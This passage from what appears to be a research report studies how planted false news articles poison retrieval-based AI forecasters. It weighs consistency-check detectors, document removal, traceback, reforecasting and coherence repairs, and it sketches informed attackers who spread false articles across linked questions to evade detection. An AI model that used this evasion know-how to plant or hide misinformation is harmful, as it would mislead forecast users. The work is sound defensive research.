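Lu and Zhang found an average change of 6 percentage points between two clean runs of the same question. If the random errors follow a normal distribution, the average size of a change is about 0.8 times its standard deviation, so the standard deviation is 0.06 / 0.8 ≈ 0.075. The gap in a negation pair, F(P) + F(not P) − 1, also combines the errors of two runs. Its standard deviation is also about 0.075 if the errors are independent, the negated question is equally noisy, and the forecaster has no lasting tendency to give answers that add up to more or less than 1.

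A two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate raises an alarm when the gap exceeds 1.96 × 0.075 ≈ 0.147. Suppose a planted article raises only the first answer, by 13 percentage points, the average effect of one false article. The gap then averages 0.13, just below the alarm level, and the test detects the manipulation about 41% of the time. Averaging four runs per question halves the standard deviation, which lowers the alarm level to 0.074 and raises detection to about 93%.

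This assumes that the article did not affect the answer to the linked question. If the answer to the negation moves half as far as it should, the gap is 6.5 points, and detection falls to 14% with one run and 41% with four. If it moves as far as it should, the detector catches the attack only as often as it raises a false alarm. Real shifts vary widely around the average. A shift of 80 points, as in the Tether case, would almost always trigger the alarm, and many smaller ones never would.

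Averaging more runs doesn't remove a contradiction that recurs in every run. The search-based forecaster that Yuan and colleagues tested had a typical gap of 22 points on negation pairs, and averaging ten runs removed 76% of the squared error. If the runs were independent, a gap of about 9 points would remain however many runs the service averaged. The table repeats the calculation with that forecaster's noise, assuming that its gaps are normally distributed around zero. The larger shift in the table is the average for five false articles.

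| Runs averaged per question | Lu and Zhang's noise, 13-point shift | Lu and Zhang's noise, 22-point shift | Yuan and colleagues' noise, 13-point shift | Yuan and colleagues' noise, 22-point shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 83% | 9% | 17% |
| 4 | 93% | over 99% | 17% | 39% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 33% | 73% |

The last two columns are only a rough guide because they combine one system's noise with shifts measured on much weaker systems. They still show how much the 93% depends on assuming that the clean errors are purely random.

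The service could remove the recurring part of a question's gap by subtracting the gap measured a week earlier. But that earlier measurement has random error too. Assuming Yuan and colleagues' noise level, four runs before and four after would catch a 13-point shift about 15% of the time, while 40 before and 40 after would catch it about 83% of the time. Genuine news could also have changed the gap during the week.

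If attackers again target 100 of 10,000 questions, 93% detection with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce 93 real alarms and 495 false ones. Under the same favourable assumptions, a stricter threshold that only 1% of clean forecasts exceed would catch 81 attacks and produce 99 false alarms, so 45% of alarms would be real.

### Removing one document at a time

After an alarm, the service can repeat the suspect forecast without one of its documents and see whether the violation disappears. Suppose it gave a 70% chance of a strike and an 80% chance of no strike, and each forecast drew on five articles, four of which were shared. The service would first remove the article that only the strike forecast used. If the probability of a strike then drops to 20%, the two forecasts agree, and the service has identified the article that caused the contradiction.

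After an alarm, the investigation should first rerun the forecast with no documents removed. Unusually large gaps trigger alarms, and some of those gaps are large by chance. A rerun will usually shrink these whether or not a document is removed, so without this control, almost any article could appear to be the cause. Testing many documents makes this kind of error more likely. If removing a harmless document has a 5% chance of appearing to solve the contradiction, ten independent removals have about a 40% chance of wrongly implicating at least one document.

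Removing single documents also fails when several planted articles make the same claim. In the Tether case, the forecaster kept all five false articles, so removing one would have left four. The service would need to group articles by the event they report and remove one group at a time.

The opposite test is to add the suspect article to the run that missed it. If the no-strike answer then falls from 80% to 30%, uneven searching caused the contradiction. If it stays at 80%, the model gives the article different weight in the two questions.

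Neither test shows whether the report is true. A genuine scoop that only one search found would produce the same results, and removing a single genuine article often changed EF-8B's forecasts too.

Removing each of five passages in turn and running each forecast four times takes 20 calls with the one-call forecaster. Lu and Zhang's forecaster would need up to 200 calls, even if it reused its summaries. The AIA Forecaster's agents choose later searches based on earlier results, so the service would have to block the document and rerun the whole system.

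*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGForensics, a similar tool for question-answering systems. It starts when a user reports a wrong answer. The tool retrieves the texts that best match the question and uses a language model to judge whether each one led to that answer. It removes the texts the model flags, retrieves replacements and repeats the process until it has a full set with none flagged. Zhang and colleagues report that it worked against three poisoning attacks and against two more that they designed to evade it.

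A forecasting service has no such report to start from until the question resolves. A consistency alarm could start the process earlier, but it would show only that some answer in the set is wrong. The judging model would also have a harder task. If it were asked which articles led to a 70% forecast of a strike, it could reasonably name every genuine article about the dispute.

### Inspecting, withholding or forecasting again

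Inspecting the documents takes the most work per alarm, but it can distinguish a false report from a true one that a search missed. A reviewer would start with articles that appeared in only some of the searches and look for confirmation from an independent source, such as the tram drivers' union.

The service would have to verify where an article came from, because checking the publisher's name isn't enough. When Lu and Zhang admitted only articles from the 2,000 most frequent publishers in their archive, false articles from obscure sites had no effect. But once the same articles carried the names of admitted publishers, they again moved forecasts by 21 points.

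It is also useful to compare the forecast with a market price. One attacked forecast gave Tether a 95% chance of insolvency, while the market price had been 9%. Another attack raised the forecast that the football club Nice would win the French league from 25% to 85%, against a market price of 1%. But that forecast was already 24 points above the market price before the attack, so the service would need to know how far its forecasts normally are from the market. The comparison also fails if the same false news has moved the price.

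Withholding the forecast protects users from a false number, but every false alarm then deprives them of a good one. Withholding also lets a saboteur suppress forecasts based on true news. A service could instead publish the forecast with a warning and withhold it only if the inspection finds no confirmation.

Another option is to forecast again in a way that limits the influence of any one article. Lu and Zhang tested a method that makes a separate forecast from each document, plus one with no documents, and takes the median. The average shift from one false article fell from 13 points to 3. The Brier score on clean forecasts improved from 0.250 to 0.222, because the method removed these small models' tendency to give higher probabilities when they read more articles. With five false articles, the shift was still 13 points, since they often outnumbered the genuine ones.

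Zhang and Stadie also combined their passage filter with partitioned retrieval, which splits the archive into eight parts. With both in place, four invented articles from different angles reversed 11% of opposed forecasts, close to the 9% that a plain rerun reversed. Sixteen copies of a genuine article with one altered fact still reversed 18%. The combination took 48 model calls, discarded 39% of the genuine passages and changed 29% of clean decisions, while a rerun changed 9%.

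Those drawbacks would be easier to accept if the service used the combination only after an alarm. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the combination would then change about 1.5% of all clean decisions, assuming alarms fall on typical questions. But this would protect only against attacks that left a contradiction. Also, a service that searches the open web can't split the archive.

### Repairing the answers

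A repair replaces contradictory answers with coherent ones. Paleka and colleagues, for example, corrected GPT-4o-mini's forecasts with a program called ArbitrageForecaster, which returns the trader's corrected probability for the original question.

One correction doesn't always make a forecaster's answers consistent. Suppose a forecaster gives 50% to a question, 60% to a rewording and 70% to a rewording of the rewording. The program adjusts the 50% against the 60% and gets about 55%. When someone asks the reworded question, the program adjusts the 60% against the 70% and gets about 65%, so the two corrected answers still differ.

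Running the program on its own output shrinks the remaining gap, but the number of calls grows quickly. With all ten rules, four levels of correction would take 49⁴, or about 5.8 million, calls. Paleka and colleagues estimated that this would cost $2,500 per question even with the inexpensive GPT-4o-mini, so they tested only a few rules. The table shows their results on the news questions after four levels of correction, or four successive corrections for expected evidence.

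| Rule corrected | Average violation of that rule | Average across all ten rules | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.036 → 0.003 and 0.013 → 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Each correction made the forecasts more consistent with the rule it targeted, but accuracy improved in only two of the four cases. Correcting for the negation rule made the forecasts less accurate and raised the failure rate on the "and" check from 20% to 65%. Correcting for the expected evidence rule gave the best overall result, perhaps because it brings in information about other events.

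Those forecasts were clean. On an attacked pair, a repair can do more harm. In the Tether example, the planted articles have raised the insolvency forecast to 95%, and the answer to the negated question is still a clean 85%. The repair formula gives

p = √(0.95 × 0.15) / (√(0.95 × 0.15) + √(0.05 × 0.85)) ≈ 0.65.

The repaired answers are 65% for insolvency and 35% against. The insolvency forecast is less extreme, but it is still more than four times the clean 15%. The repair also lowered the other answer, which was sound, by 50 points. The two answers now add up to 100%, so anyone who checks them later will find no sign of the attack.

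### Why repair works better for honest mistakes

Repairing human forecasts has a good theoretical basis. In *Probabilistic Coherence and Proper Scoring Rules*, Predd, Seiringer and colleagues (2009) proved that for any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set gets a better total score whatever happens. The result holds for a broad class of scoring rules, including the Brier score.

The theorem guarantees that a repair improves the total score, but not that it improves each answer, and it can't identify which answer to trust. For the Tether pair, the best repair of 95% and 85% under the Brier score is 55% and 45%. If Tether stays solvent, this repair lowers the total squared error from 0.925 to 0.605 but raises the error on the negated question from about 0.02 to 0.30. Trusting the 85% and replacing the 95% with 15% would have lowered the total to 0.045.

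In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013) asked people extra related questions, adjusted each person's answers to make them coherent, and gave more weight to the people whose original answers had been more coherent. The resulting group forecasts were more accurate than a simple average. This makes sense if incoherent answers are a sign of carelessness or ignorance, and the comparisons between language models support this explanation for some checks.

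An attacker breaks the assumption that more coherent forecasters know more. Suppose one forecaster reads the false strike report before answering each of the two questions, and gives 70% and 30%. Another hasn't read it and gives a noisy 15% and 70%, which a repair changes to about 22% and 78%. A simple average puts the chance of a strike at 46%. If the coherent forecaster gets twice the weight, the average rises to 54%. Weighting by coherence therefore gives more influence to the forecaster that the attacker deceived most thoroughly. The attacker also makes errors less independent, because one article can mislead many forecasters in the same direction.

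More linked answers can help, but only if the planted article missed most of the searches behind them. For several wordings of one question, the arbitrage repair averages the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). If one wording of the Tether question gets 95% and four get 15%, the repaired answer is 31% and the median is 15%. If the article reached four of the five wordings, so that four get 95% and one gets 15%, the repaired answer is 88% and the median is 95%.

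### The experiment that would test it

Lu and Zhang's set-up would be a practical place to start because it has 500 resolved questions, a private archive and attacks whose effects on the original questions are already known. One run of a forecaster on all 500 questions took about 2.5 hours on a single graphics processor. Asking four linked questions four times each would take about 40 hours per condition, or 280 hours for the seven conditions below, compared with about 90 hours for their whole study.

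| Condition | Purpose |
|---|---|
| No added article | Measures ordinary contradictions and sets the alarm level |
| One neutral article | Shows the effect of an extra document |
| Five neutral articles | Shows the effect of several extra documents |
| One genuine, decisive report | Shows how often true news sounds the alarm |
| One false article | Tests the simplest attack |
| Five false articles about the original question | Tests a stronger attacker who doesn't expect the checks |
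| Five false articles spread across the linked questions | Tests an attacker who does |

The genuine report is the most important control. Zhang and Stadie used ordinary recent stories as their genuine reports. A fairer comparison would take real reports that strongly favoured one answer, remove them from the archive for the clean runs and then put them back. These reports would have to predate the resolution and not state the outcome.

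Half of the attacks should push the probability down, to allow for the small models' upward bias. The researchers should also record which searches returned each article, so that they can tell which attacks reached the linked questions.

The main result would be a curve that plots the share of attacked forecasts the detector catches against the share of clean forecasts it flags, at every alarm level. A second curve should treat alarms on the genuine reports as the false alarms. If the detector flags planted reports no more often than genuine ones, it can't distinguish between them.

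The low end of the curve matters most, and measuring it takes many clean questions. Five false alarms in 500 clean questions would suggest a rate of 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.3% to 2.3%. The researchers should set the alarm level on one group of questions and test it on another, because a level chosen and tested on the same questions would look better than it is.

Whoever sets up the detector should also compare it with a much simpler alarm that sounds whenever a forecast changes by more than a set amount from one day to the next. That alarm needs no linked questions and would still sound if a planted article moved all the answers together. If it caught as many attacks at the same false-alarm rate, the linked questions would add work without improving detection.

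The experiment should include at least two versions of the informed attacker, one who knows the ten rules but must guess the second events and one who knows the exact questions. Each should have the same number of articles as the uninformed attacker. Otherwise, a fall in detection could come from the extra articles instead of the knowledge. After testing small models, the researchers should repeat the experiment on multi-agent systems like the ones Zhang and Stadie rebuilt.
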